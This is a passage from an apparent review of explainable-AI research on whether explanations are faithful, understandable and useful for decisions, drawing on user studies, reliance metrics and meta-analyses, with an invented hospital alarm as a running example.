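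The philosopher Will Fleisher defends simplified explanations by comparing them with idealised models in science, which can aid understanding even though they are partly false. The ideal gas law, for example, leaves out the size of molecules and the forces between them, yet it explains why pressure rises when a sealed container of gas is heated. The comparison holds only if people know where the simplification fails. Physicists know that the law becomes inaccurate at high pressures and low temperatures, so they know when to stop using it. The explanation "Lactate is high" would be a similar idealisation for a nurse who knew that it was exact on ward B and unreliable elsewhere. Without that knowledge, the nurse cannot tell whether the explanation is a helpful simplification or a mistake.

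An explanation for an operator can leave things out and idealise if the developer has checked where it holds and the operator knows its limits. A readable model makes that check easier, and is the better choice where it performs as well as a less readable one.

### Soundness and completeness in a song recommender

In *Too much, too little, or just right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) report an experiment that gives some reason to doubt that more faithful explanations are harder to understand. They divided faithfulness into soundness (nothing but the truth) and completeness (the whole truth). "Lactate is high" is sound but incomplete, while "blood pressure is falling" is unsound. They gave 17 people explanations of a song recommender that varied in soundness and completeness, and examined how accurately each person then understood the system.

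Completeness mattered more than soundness. Adding certain kinds of information improved people's understanding and made them more likely to think the explanations were worth the effort of reading. People found very unsound explanations mentally demanding and lost trust in them. Kulesza and colleagues later recommended explanations that are sound, complete and built up in steps, but do not overwhelm the user. Non-experts who received such explanations understood a system better than those whose explanations were less sound and complete.

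Seventeen people are too few to settle how much of each property an explanation needs. They could also take their time, and their mistakes had no serious consequences. The result is therefore more relevant to training a nurse to use the alarm than to deciding what to show when it sounds. It also does not show that soundness is optional, because a false statement about a song can lead to nothing worse than a dull playlist.

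### Whether faithfulness scores predict usefulness

If faithful explanations help people, methods with better faithfulness scores should help them more. Colin and colleagues tested this with 1,150 people recruited online, of whom about 720 passed the study's checks. Participants had to learn to predict an image classifier's answers. In each of three rounds, they studied five images and the classifier's answers, and most also saw heatmaps. They then predicted its answers for seven new images without heatmaps, so they could not read the answers off a heatmap.

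There were three tasks. In the first, a classifier told huskies from wolves mainly by the background, such as snow. In the second, a classifier distinguished the leaves of two plant families that non-experts find hard to tell apart. In the third, a classifier often confused red foxes with kit foxes, and it had misclassified half of the images used. The table shows participants' accuracy relative to that of people who saw no heatmap, so a figure above 1 means the heatmaps helped.

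| Heatmap method | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map of eye-catching areas that ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM was the most helpful heatmap in the husky task. By the last round, people who had studied with it predicted 84% of the classifier's answers, compared with 63% for those who had seen no heatmap. No method helped with the foxes.

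Colin and colleagues then compared these results with each method's faithfulness score on the deletion test. The relationship was weak and possibly negative. In the two tasks where heatmaps helped, the least useful methods were among those with the best scores. The visual similarity of the highlighted areas in the two classes was a better predictor of the failure on foxes. A heatmap that highlights a fox's ears does not show which feature of the ears matters. The visual complexity of the heatmaps did not explain the failure either.

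Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested decisions instead of predictions by asking 320 lay participants to judge whether a classifier had labelled a photograph correctly. They saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence, and some also saw a heatmap or the three most similar training images with that label. One group judged labels for everyday photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 categories, and another judged labels for dog breeds. A third of the labels were right, a third were wrong on unaltered images, and a third were wrong because the researchers had altered the image to fool the classifier.

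| Shown with the label and confidence | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the main object that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, similar images helped people most, and significantly more than Grad-CAM did. On dog images, people were significantly less accurate with either similar images or Extremal Perturbation heatmaps than with the label and confidence alone. Eleven machine-learning researchers also took the ImageNet test. The six who saw similar images averaged 77%, and the five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps averaged 68%, but these groups were too small to support a firm conclusion.

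Nguyen and colleagues then compared people's accuracy on each image with three automatic scores for its heatmap. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were 0.15, 0.21 and 0.22. All the others were between −0.12 and 0.07. Even a correlation of 0.22 means the score accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy.

These three scores, however, measure how well a heatmap overlaps with a box that a person drew around the object. This is closer to plausibility, so the comparison is no evidence either way about faithfulness. It also covered only photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, so it could not show whether better heatmaps help people catch mistakes. The comparison is still a good reason not to judge heatmaps by their overlap with human boxes.

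In the remaining case, the deletion test of Colin and colleagues, the score itself is a likely source of the problem. Picard and colleagues found its rankings unstable, and in *AttributionLab* it only partly recovered a known correct answer. Six methods on a few tasks also provide very few data points for estimating a correlation.

The table from that study gives some support for faithfulness, because it suggests that information about a model helps people predict that model. In both tasks where heatmaps helped, people did worse with the map that ignored the classifier than with any of the six methods that used it. In the husky task, they did slightly worse with that map than with no map.

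In the Nguyen experiment, by contrast, a map made without using the classifier did about as well as Grad-CAM. The difference is probably due to the task. People can use what they know about birds to judge whether a photograph shows a particular bird, so a map that merely outlines the bird may help as much as one that explains the classifier. An operator who knows the subject well may decide correctly without understanding the model, and will need to understand it mainly when they cannot tell from their own knowledge that the model is wrong.

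Both experiments are therefore evidence against using automatic scores instead of tests with people, but they do not show that operators can do without faithful explanations. A heatmap could be perfectly faithful and still fail to help people with the foxes, because it does not convey the fact they need.

### Two official texts

Two public bodies have tried to state both requirements together. Phillips and colleagues, in their report for the US standards institute, propose four principles:

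1. Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
2. Meaningful: the intended users can understand them.
3. Explanation accuracy: they correctly reflect how the system reached its output.
4. Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The explanation "blood pressure is falling" satisfies the first principle, which sets no standard of quality, and also the second. Only the third rules it out. The fourth deals with a different danger, a clear and accurate explanation of an output that the system should never have given. Their example is a bird classifier that receives a picture of an apple and should answer that it found no bird. The hospital alarm would need to respond similarly when a lactate result is missing, instead of treating the result as normal.

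Phillips and colleagues allow explanations to leave out detail. They cite the US weather service's alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which omits the reasons for the warning but gets people to act quickly. They note that a little more information might help when people ignore warnings after too many false alarms, which also happens in hospital wards. The principles set no minimum level for either property, so a designer has to decide how much accuracy to give up for brevity.

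European law goes further, because people can enforce it. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the full judgment in the case of the Austrian customer who could not get a phone contract, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this as an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form. The explanation must therefore be both faithful ("actually applied") and comprehensible ("intelligible"). Neither the bare algorithm nor a description of every step would be acceptable, and a company must explain its decisions however complex its system is.

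The facts of the case show why both are necessary. According to the Austrian court that referred it, the credit agency had sent the customer information suggesting that her credit standing was very good, although the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to afford the contract. The agency's statement that it had given certain data about her equal weight was easy to understand but did not account for the refusal. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that, if there were two different results, the agency had to explain how it had reached the one behind the refusal.

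The Austrian court also worried that the customer could not check whether an explanation was true. Its expert had recommended giving her the formula, her value for each factor and a year of scores produced by the same rule, but the judgment does not grant her all of this. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. That body can then compare the explanation with the system even when the customer cannot. The right to an explanation belongs to the person affected by a decision based solely on automated processing, so it would not normally apply to an alarm that a nurse has to judge.

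## Testing whether people understand the explanation

Both official texts require explanations that people can understand. Asking readers whether they understood is an unreliable check, because people often feel that they understand a system when they cannot predict what it will do. In a simulation test, readers have to predict the system's behavior.

### How to run a simulation test

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, describe two versions. Their forward test has four steps:

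1. Participants study 16 cases with the right answer and the model's output, but no explanations.
2. They put these cases away and predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases.
3. They study the first 16 cases again, this time with explanations.
4. They put the explanations away and predict the same new cases again.

The score is the gain in accuracy from step 2 to step 4. People might also improve because they have studied the same cases twice, so it is safer to add a second group that goes through all four steps without explanations.

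Participants have to put the explanations away before predicting the model's output because some explanations reveal it. LIME, for example, displays the model's predicted probability. The first round, without explanations, matters because people can learn a lot from examples alone. Participants must also answer every question, since otherwise a method whose explanations cover only a few cases could score well on those alone. The cases must include the model's mistakes as often as its successes. Otherwise, a nurse could predict a good alarm quite well by judging how ill each patient is, without understanding the alarm.

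Most test patients for the invented hospital alarm should have high lactate, because a nurse could answer correctly for the others by always saying "no alarm".

In the counterfactual test, participants see a case and the model's output, then predict the output after a change to the case. They do this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. For the alarm, the question might be "Would it still go off if this patient were on ward A?" A nurse who had read "lactate is high" would probably say yes. The correct answer is no, as the message that mentions the ward makes clear.

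The forward test shows whether people have a general picture of the model that they can apply to new cases, which is what an operator needs from training. It also tests memory, and some of Hase and Bansal's participants struggled to remember what they had learned. The counterfactual test shows whether an explanation conveys what one decision depended on. This is closer to what the nurse needs when the alarm sounds, but someone can pass it without knowing how the model treats a very different patient. The altered cases can also be unrealistic, as in one of Hase and Bansal's altered film reviews, which praised a film as "vibrant with devoid events".

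Both versions test comprehensibility and faithfulness together. People gain nothing from an explanation they cannot follow, and an explanation that misdescribes the model leads them to wrong predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes simulation as a special case of a faithfulness test, in which a person or a language model makes the predictions. Developers cannot tell from a low score which property is missing, so they should check faithfulness first. Neither version tests whether people can tell when the model is wrong, because they only have to predict what it will do.

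### Few methods pass

Hase and Bansal tested five methods on 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The methods were LIME; Anchor, which gives a rule that nearly guarantees the output; a series of edits that ends by changing the output; a similar example called a prototype; and a combination of all four. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used a table of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. It groups the same 2,166 predictions twice, first by type of data and then by type of test.

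| Method | Film reviews | Income data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Series of edits | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Combination | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two figures in bold are statistically significant, and in 20 comparisons chance alone would produce about one such result. The margins of error are around 10 points either way, so some of the other methods may help modestly.

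In one example, the explanations did not help participants predict how the model would rate an altered sentence. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. It rated the altered version, which began "A teary film" and had two other words changed, as negative. Anchor had given "bittersweet" as the reason for the first rating, which doesn't help a reader predict the rating of a sentence without that word. Only 7 of 13 predictions were right after participants had seen explanations, and no explanation method improved accuracy over the first round.

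Tests like this are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ones. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), annotators judge whether an explanation logically implies an answer to an altered question. The explanation's precision is the share of these implied answers that match the model's actual answers. This method reduces differences between annotators, but precision leaves out questions whose answers the explanation does not imply, so a very narrow explanation can score well. The paper therefore measures generality separately.

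More recent work replaces the human participants with language models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can answer without using the explanation. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), five language models of different strengths predicted another model's behaviour on open-ended prompts. That model's original explanations did not help them. After further training, its explanations helped the weak predictors but made the strong ones' predictions worse. How well a language model predicts from an explanation is therefore poor evidence of what a nurse will understand from it.

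### Easier to predict, harder to correct

Being able to predict a model's output may not help people use the model better. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

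In the first experiment, four groups saw a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment and was either clear, with its calculation displayed, or a black box. Everyone saw all eight facts. For the apartments that the researchers used to compare the four groups, the predictions were the same after rounding, so any difference in behaviour between these groups came from how the model was presented. A fifth group had no model.

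The clear two-input model's predictions were easy to work out by hand. It added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000. Participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, and finally gave their own estimate of the price. Ten of the twelve test apartments were ordinary. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, but the model did not use the number of bedrooms. For an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, it predicted about $1.5 million, which the researchers considered far too high.

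The table gives the size of each effect in standard deviations, calculated from the test statistics.

| Effect | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4, without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of the clear two-input model when people predicted its output | 0.9 | 1.0 | – | – |
| Difference between the clear two-input and black-box eight-input models in how closely people followed them on ordinary apartments | 0.1 (not significant) | 0.1 (not significant) | 0.1 (not significant) | – |
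| Disadvantage of clear models when people corrected the price of the three-bathroom apartment | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 (not significant) | 0.4 |

The clear two-input model was much easier to predict than the other three, but people did not follow it more closely, even though copying its predictions would have made them more accurate. The first experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so a large benefit is unlikely. People also felt slightly more confident in the clear two-input model than in the eight-input black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not act on that confidence.

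The third effect was smaller but more worrying: people who could see the calculation stayed closer to the model's inflated price. The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and prices typical of the United States, and the results were much the same.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned that there would be a model. This time, transparency did not make the model's mistakes harder to correct. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on display had overloaded earlier participants, who then failed to notice the odd layout. Another possible explanation was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, participants gave their own estimate while their guess of the model's prediction was still in view, and those with a clear model had guessed its inflated prediction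 more accurately.

In the fourth experiment, participants did not make those guesses. All 800 used the two-input model, in either a clear or a black-box version, and half saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people with the clear model again corrected it less than those with the black box. Among people who saw the warning, the difference was zero for the three-bathroom apartment and a non-significant 0.2 for an even more unusual one.

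This shows that the guesses were not the whole cause. It fits the overload account but does not prove it, because a visible calculation might also make a price look justified, and a warning would weaken that effect too. In the first two experiments, people who saw the clear model with eight inputs did worst of the four groups at predicting the model's output, following it and estimating prices. This also supports overload, though the researchers noticed it only afterwards.

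The participants were lay people who were paid a flat fee and worked with simple price formulas. Nurses might notice an unusual case more readily, but the experiments are still a good reason not to fill an alarm screen with the points table. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest flagging unusual cases, asking people for their own judgement first, and hiding the calculation until someone requests it.

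### Accurate highlights that people misread

The apartment model's numbers were at least unambiguous. Many explanations of text instead show how important each word is by the strength of its colour. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether readers perceive the importance that the colours are meant to convey.

Fifty people each saw 150 short review sentences with words shaded in red, and rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, from 1 to 7. The researchers had chosen the shading at random, so the words' other properties should have made no difference. The strength of the colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, but irrelevant factors also affected them. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters, possibly because longer words have a larger coloured area. They were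 lower in longer sentences and rose gradually over the session. Words with strong positive or negative meanings got higher ratings, which suggests that people partly rated what they thought should matter. One participant gave a red full stop only 3, unsure why a full stop would be important.

A second study, with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, confirmed the effects of word length, sentence length and drift. It also found effects of capital letters, grammatical role and the word's position in the sentence. In a third study, 60 people saw real attribution scores from Integrated Gradients, and word length again distorted their ratings.

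*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) examined whether the colour of one word changes how people interpret the next. In the study, 100 people rated coloured words in sentences from Wikipedia. When the shading was random, a strongly coloured word on the left raised the rating of a moderately coloured word in the same phrase, as "New" might for "York". Strongly coloured neighbours outside the phrase lowered the rating. When the shading showed SHAP scores, neighbours also affected ratings, but in a different pattern, so a designer can't correct for them with one simple rule.

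Schuff and colleagues tried two corrections. In the first, they used the earlier ratings to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, and made those words paler or darker. This removed the drift over the session but introduced a new distortion by word length. In the second, they replaced the colours with a bar chart above the text. Every word had a bar of the same width, which eliminated the effect of word length. Neither correction removed most of the other effects, including people's habit of judging a colour against the rest of the sentence.

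The studies measured ratings, so they do not show how often a misread highlight leads to a wrong prediction or decision. But in a clinical note that reads "no fever", for example, the short word "no" reverses the meaning, and a nurse might underrate it even if the model weighted it correctly. Bars are a sensible default for short texts, and a designer who uses colour should test it on the intended readers.

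### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

An operator also needs to notice when an explanation belongs to a wrong answer. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether people can do this, using 19 studies of image classifiers with 950 participants. They compared Grad-CAM heatmaps with explanations from three models designed to be interpretable. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches of an image and shows it as a heatmap. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the image to parts of training images.

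In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. They did not see the name of the predicted class, so they had to rely on the explanation.

| Explanation | Images | Right predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Birds | 72% | 67% |
| BagNet | Birds | 76% | 58% |
| ProtoPNet | Birds | 73% | 54% |
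| ProtoTree | Birds | 66% | 63% |
| Grad-CAM | Everyday objects | 71% | 55% |
| BagNet | Everyday objects | 66% | 64% |

On average, people believed 60% of the wrong predictions and 71% of the right ones, so the explanations did little to help them tell the two apart. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to see evidence as supporting what one already believes. But the task had no group without explanations, so some participants may have assumed that a computer is usually right.

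A second task avoids this problem. Participants saw four possible answers for one image, each with its own explanation, and chose the answer they thought was correct. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM explanations of bird images, participants chose correctly 71% of the time when the model was right but only 26% when it was wrong. With BagNet, they chose correctly 46% and 32% of the time, respectively.

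In a kind of simulation test, Kim and colleagues also asked participants which of the four answers the model had given. BagNet always chooses the class with the most strongly activated heatmap, so participants only had to pick the reddest of four pictures. On birds, they succeeded 50% of the time when the model was right and 30% when it was wrong. People therefore can't reliably apply a model's rule by eye, even when the rule is simple.

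### Why ratings cannot replace a test

Participants in *HIVE* valued the explanations enough that they would choose a model without them only if it were 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate. Such preferences matter because people may not use a system they dislike, but preferring a model with explanations doesn't show that people understand them.

An explanation can persuade people without containing any information. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) takes this idea from an experiment in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copier. For a small job, 60% agreed when the researcher gave no reason, 94% when the reason was being in a rush, and 93% when it was the empty "because I have to make copies".

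Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people a mock-up of a diet app and asked them to plan meals for their mother. One group got no explanations, one got real ones, and one got placebos such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

| Out of 10 people in each group | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
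| Felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the recommended salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Groups of ten are too small for firm conclusions. Empty or false explanations also do not always persuade people. In Spillner, Ringe and colleagues' *My, my, how can I resist you?*, people judged whether songs had won the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer of them followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none. Poor explanations can also reduce trust in a good system. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. Trust can therefore rise or fall for reasons unrelated to how well the system works.

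A placebo group is useful in objective tests too. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, asked 796 people which of two models would predict rental prices more accurately. On one version of the data, people with SHAP explanations chose correctly 69.5% of the time, and people with random importance scores did so 60.2% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suspect that the second group simply chose the model with the smaller error on the screen, which was the right choice in six cases out of ten. The information in SHAP therefore added about 9 points on this data, whereas a comparison with the 50% expected from guessing would have suggested about 20.

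Another weakness of self-rated understanding is that people tend to overestimate how well they understand things, especially causes. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, as Wilson describes in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) found the same illusion with SHAP explanations in studies of 40 and 107 people, whose sense of understanding fell once the researchers examined it. In *HIVE*, participants' average self-rated understanding fell from 3.8 out of 5 after the task to 3.5 after they learned their scores.

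Hase and Bansal compared ratings directly with performance. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons behind the output, then predicted the output for an altered case. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in prediction accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so ratings may be unrelated to accuracy. A combination of four explanation methods was among the highest rated, but it did not clearly improve predictions.

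### When a prediction test misleads

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) questions the use of prediction tests. People saw photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In another, 65 people saw its answer and made their own decision.

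| Measure | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at predicting the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred by people who predicted the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people who made decisions | 37% | 63% |
| Accuracy of decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy of decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The prediction test found no difference in accuracy between the explanations, but people making decisions caught far more of the AI's mistakes when the explanation showed similar meals. Yet they preferred the other explanation and trusted it more. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

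Their prediction test was weaker than Hase and Bansal's, because the explanations stayed in view and every group had them. A better test might have found the difference. But any prediction test is limited because participants have to study the explanation to do the task, while an operator making a decision can skip it and accept the AI's answer.

A small follow-up supports this account. Eleven people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction test. Talking probably made them examine explanations they would otherwise have skimmed. A hospital that asks nurses to think aloud in a trial may therefore overestimate how carefully they will read the same message when an alarm sounds.

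## Testing whether the explanation improves decisions

To find out whether an explanation improves decisions, researchers have to compare the decisions people make with and without it. Counting correct decisions is not enough, because people can get more right just by following the AI more often.

### How to measure reliance

Suppose two groups answer 100 yes/no questions with the help of an AI that is right on 80 of them. One group sees only the AI's advice, and the other also sees explanations.

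| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, out of 80 | 56 (70%) | 68 (85%) |
| Wrong advice accepted, out of 20 | 10 (50%) | 13 (65%) |
| Wrong advice rejected, out of 20 | 10 | 7 |
| Correct answers | 66 | 75 |

When a question has only two possible answers, anyone who rejects wrong advice answers correctly. The number of correct answers is therefore the number of times people accept right advice plus the number of times they reject wrong advice.

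The group with explanations got nine more answers right, but it was no better at telling good advice from bad. It accepted both correct and wrong advice 15 percentage points more often, so the gap between the two acceptance rates stayed at 20 points. Its members followed the AI more often, which raises scores when the AI is usually right, and they would have scored 80 by accepting all of its advice.

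The effect on accuracy depends on the AI. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, and people accept a share a of its right advice and b of its wrong advice, then

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b).

When explanations raise both a and b by 15 points, accuracy changes by 15 × (2p − 1) points. For the AI above, that is a gain of 9 points. If the AI were right in 50 cases, both groups would score 60, and if it were right in 30, the explanations would lower accuracy by 6 points. Three experiments could therefore show that the same explanations help, do nothing or do harm, even though people reacted to them in the same way each time.

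Researchers should therefore separately report over-reliance (the share of wrong advice that people accept) and under-reliance (the share of right advice that people reject). In the example, explanations raise over-reliance from 50% to 65% and lower under-reliance from 30% to 15%.

A person with high over-reliance may still be using good judgement. Someone who accepts all the advice has an over-reliance of 100% and still outperforms both groups. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes outcome-graded reliance, which judges each decision by whether the advice turned out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, which judges whether following the AI was a sensible policy. A person who cannot check the advice, and knows that the AI is right more often than they are, has good reason to follow it every time.

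But if that is the best policy, the person adds nothing. The usual reason for keeping both is complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone. To beat the AI, people have to reject more wrong advice than right advice. The group with explanations rejected wrong advice 7 times and right advice 12 times, so it got 5 fewer answers right than the AI.

Acceptance can also be a coincidence. A nurse who had already decided to see a patient when the alarm sounded did not rely on the alarm. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of reliance and found that 20 of them asked people for an answer before showing the advice and again afterwards. This allows two further measures:

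- Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they began wrong and the AI is right.
- Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they began right and the AI is wrong.

Suppose that people in both groups would answer 60% of the questions correctly without help, whether or not the AI was right, and that nobody changes an answer the AI agrees with. Their initial answers would then be wrong in 32 of the 80 cases where the AI is right, and right in 12 of the 20 cases where it is wrong.

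| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 8 of 32 (25%) | 20 of 32 (63%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 10 of 12 (83%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |

The explanations persuaded people to give up wrong answers, but also to give up right ones.

Asking for a first answer has the drawback of changing the task. *To Trust or to Think*, by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, used it as one of three "cognitive forcing" designs meant to reduce over-reliance by making people think before they accept advice. The other two made people wait for the advice or ask for it. A study that collects first answers may therefore find less over-reliance than would occur on a hospital ward where the alarm always comes first.

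### When the AI is about as accurate as the person

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) observed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in earlier studies crediting explanations with improving decisions, the AI was usually much more accurate than the participants, and the team did worse than the AI alone. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. As in the invented example, explanations could have raised accuracy there just by making people more likely to follow the AI's advice.

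Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test.

| Task | Questions | AI alone | People alone, in pilot studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 50 | 84% | 87% |
| Book reviews | 50 | 84% | 85% |
| Law-school questions | 20 | 65% | 67% |

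The researchers recruited 1,626 people online, and each group ended up with about 100. One group worked alone. Another saw the AI's answer and its confidence in that answer. The remaining groups also saw explanations, which gave reasons for the AI's answer, for its two most likely answers, or for one or two answers depending on how confident the AI was. For the reviews, LIME picked out influential words, and in one version a researcher chose the phrases instead. No automatic method could explain the law-school answers, so a researcher wrote short arguments based on a test-preparation book, including arguments for wrong options.

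Participants earned money for each correct answer. On the reviews, they also earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not do by copying an AI that scored 84%.

People who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better on all three tasks than either the AI alone or people working alone. On beer reviews, they were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for people working alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve performance on any task. On beer reviews, people who also saw the reasons for the AI's answer were right 88% of the time.

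Although these totals were similar, explanations made people more accurate on beer reviews and law-school questions when the AI was right, and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw explanations did 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Most people could correctly judge the book reviews that the AI got wrong by themselves, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that such obvious mistakes led participants to rely on the AI less.

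In the switching format, the AI also gave reasons for the other answer when it was unsure. This was more promising because people agreed with the AI less often, but their accuracy did not improve, perhaps because doubting an answer is easier than finding the right one. Replacing LIME's words with phrases chosen by a researcher did not help significantly either, although 70% of beer reviewers who saw those phrases called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

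The confidence score was hard to improve on because it showed people which reviews to check. The AI misjudged 8 of the 50 reviews in each set, and 7 of those 8 were among the 25 it was least confident about. This worked partly because Bansal and colleagues had first corrected the scores, which originally matched the AI's accuracy poorly. A hospital testing an explanation of its alarm should therefore compare it with an alarm that shows a well-calibrated probability. If it compares the explanation with an alarm alone, it may credit the explanation with a benefit that the probability could provide.

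The law-school result is weaker evidence about faithful explanations because the written arguments did not describe how the AI had chosen its answer. The result shows how people respond to a plausible case for an answer, whatever its source.

### What the pooled results show

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. To make results from different tasks comparable, it usually divides the difference between two groups' average scores by the typical spread of individual scores. On the beer reviews that spread was about 5 percentage points, so an effect of 0.1 would have been a difference of half a percentage point in accuracy.

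*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled nine articles, and *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 27. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) used 370 results from 106 experiments to examine the broader question of whether people and AI do better together.

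| Comparison | Source | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, against no help | Schemmer and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
| AI advice with explanations, against no help | Haag | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice with explanations, against AI advice alone | Schemmer and colleagues | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| AI advice with explanations, against AI advice alone | Haag | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
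| Person with AI, against person alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two | Vaccaro and colleagues | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

In the top two rows, the people who saw explanations also received the AI's advice, so the large effects are not evidence that explanations help. In some studies, Schemmer and colleagues even counted confidence scores as explanations. The middle two rows isolate what explanations add to the advice, which is very little. The 2022 estimate rests on only 999 observations, so it could not rule out a moderate benefit or harm. Haag had 7,706 participants, enough to detect a small benefit.

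Even that small benefit may be overstated. Haag graded each study for its risk of bias, for instance from unclear random assignment or from dropping participants afterwards. The added effect of explanations was 0.28 in studies with a high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, which was not significantly different from zero. Feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples did not differ significantly from one another. On average, the explanations tested so far seem to barely improve decisions.

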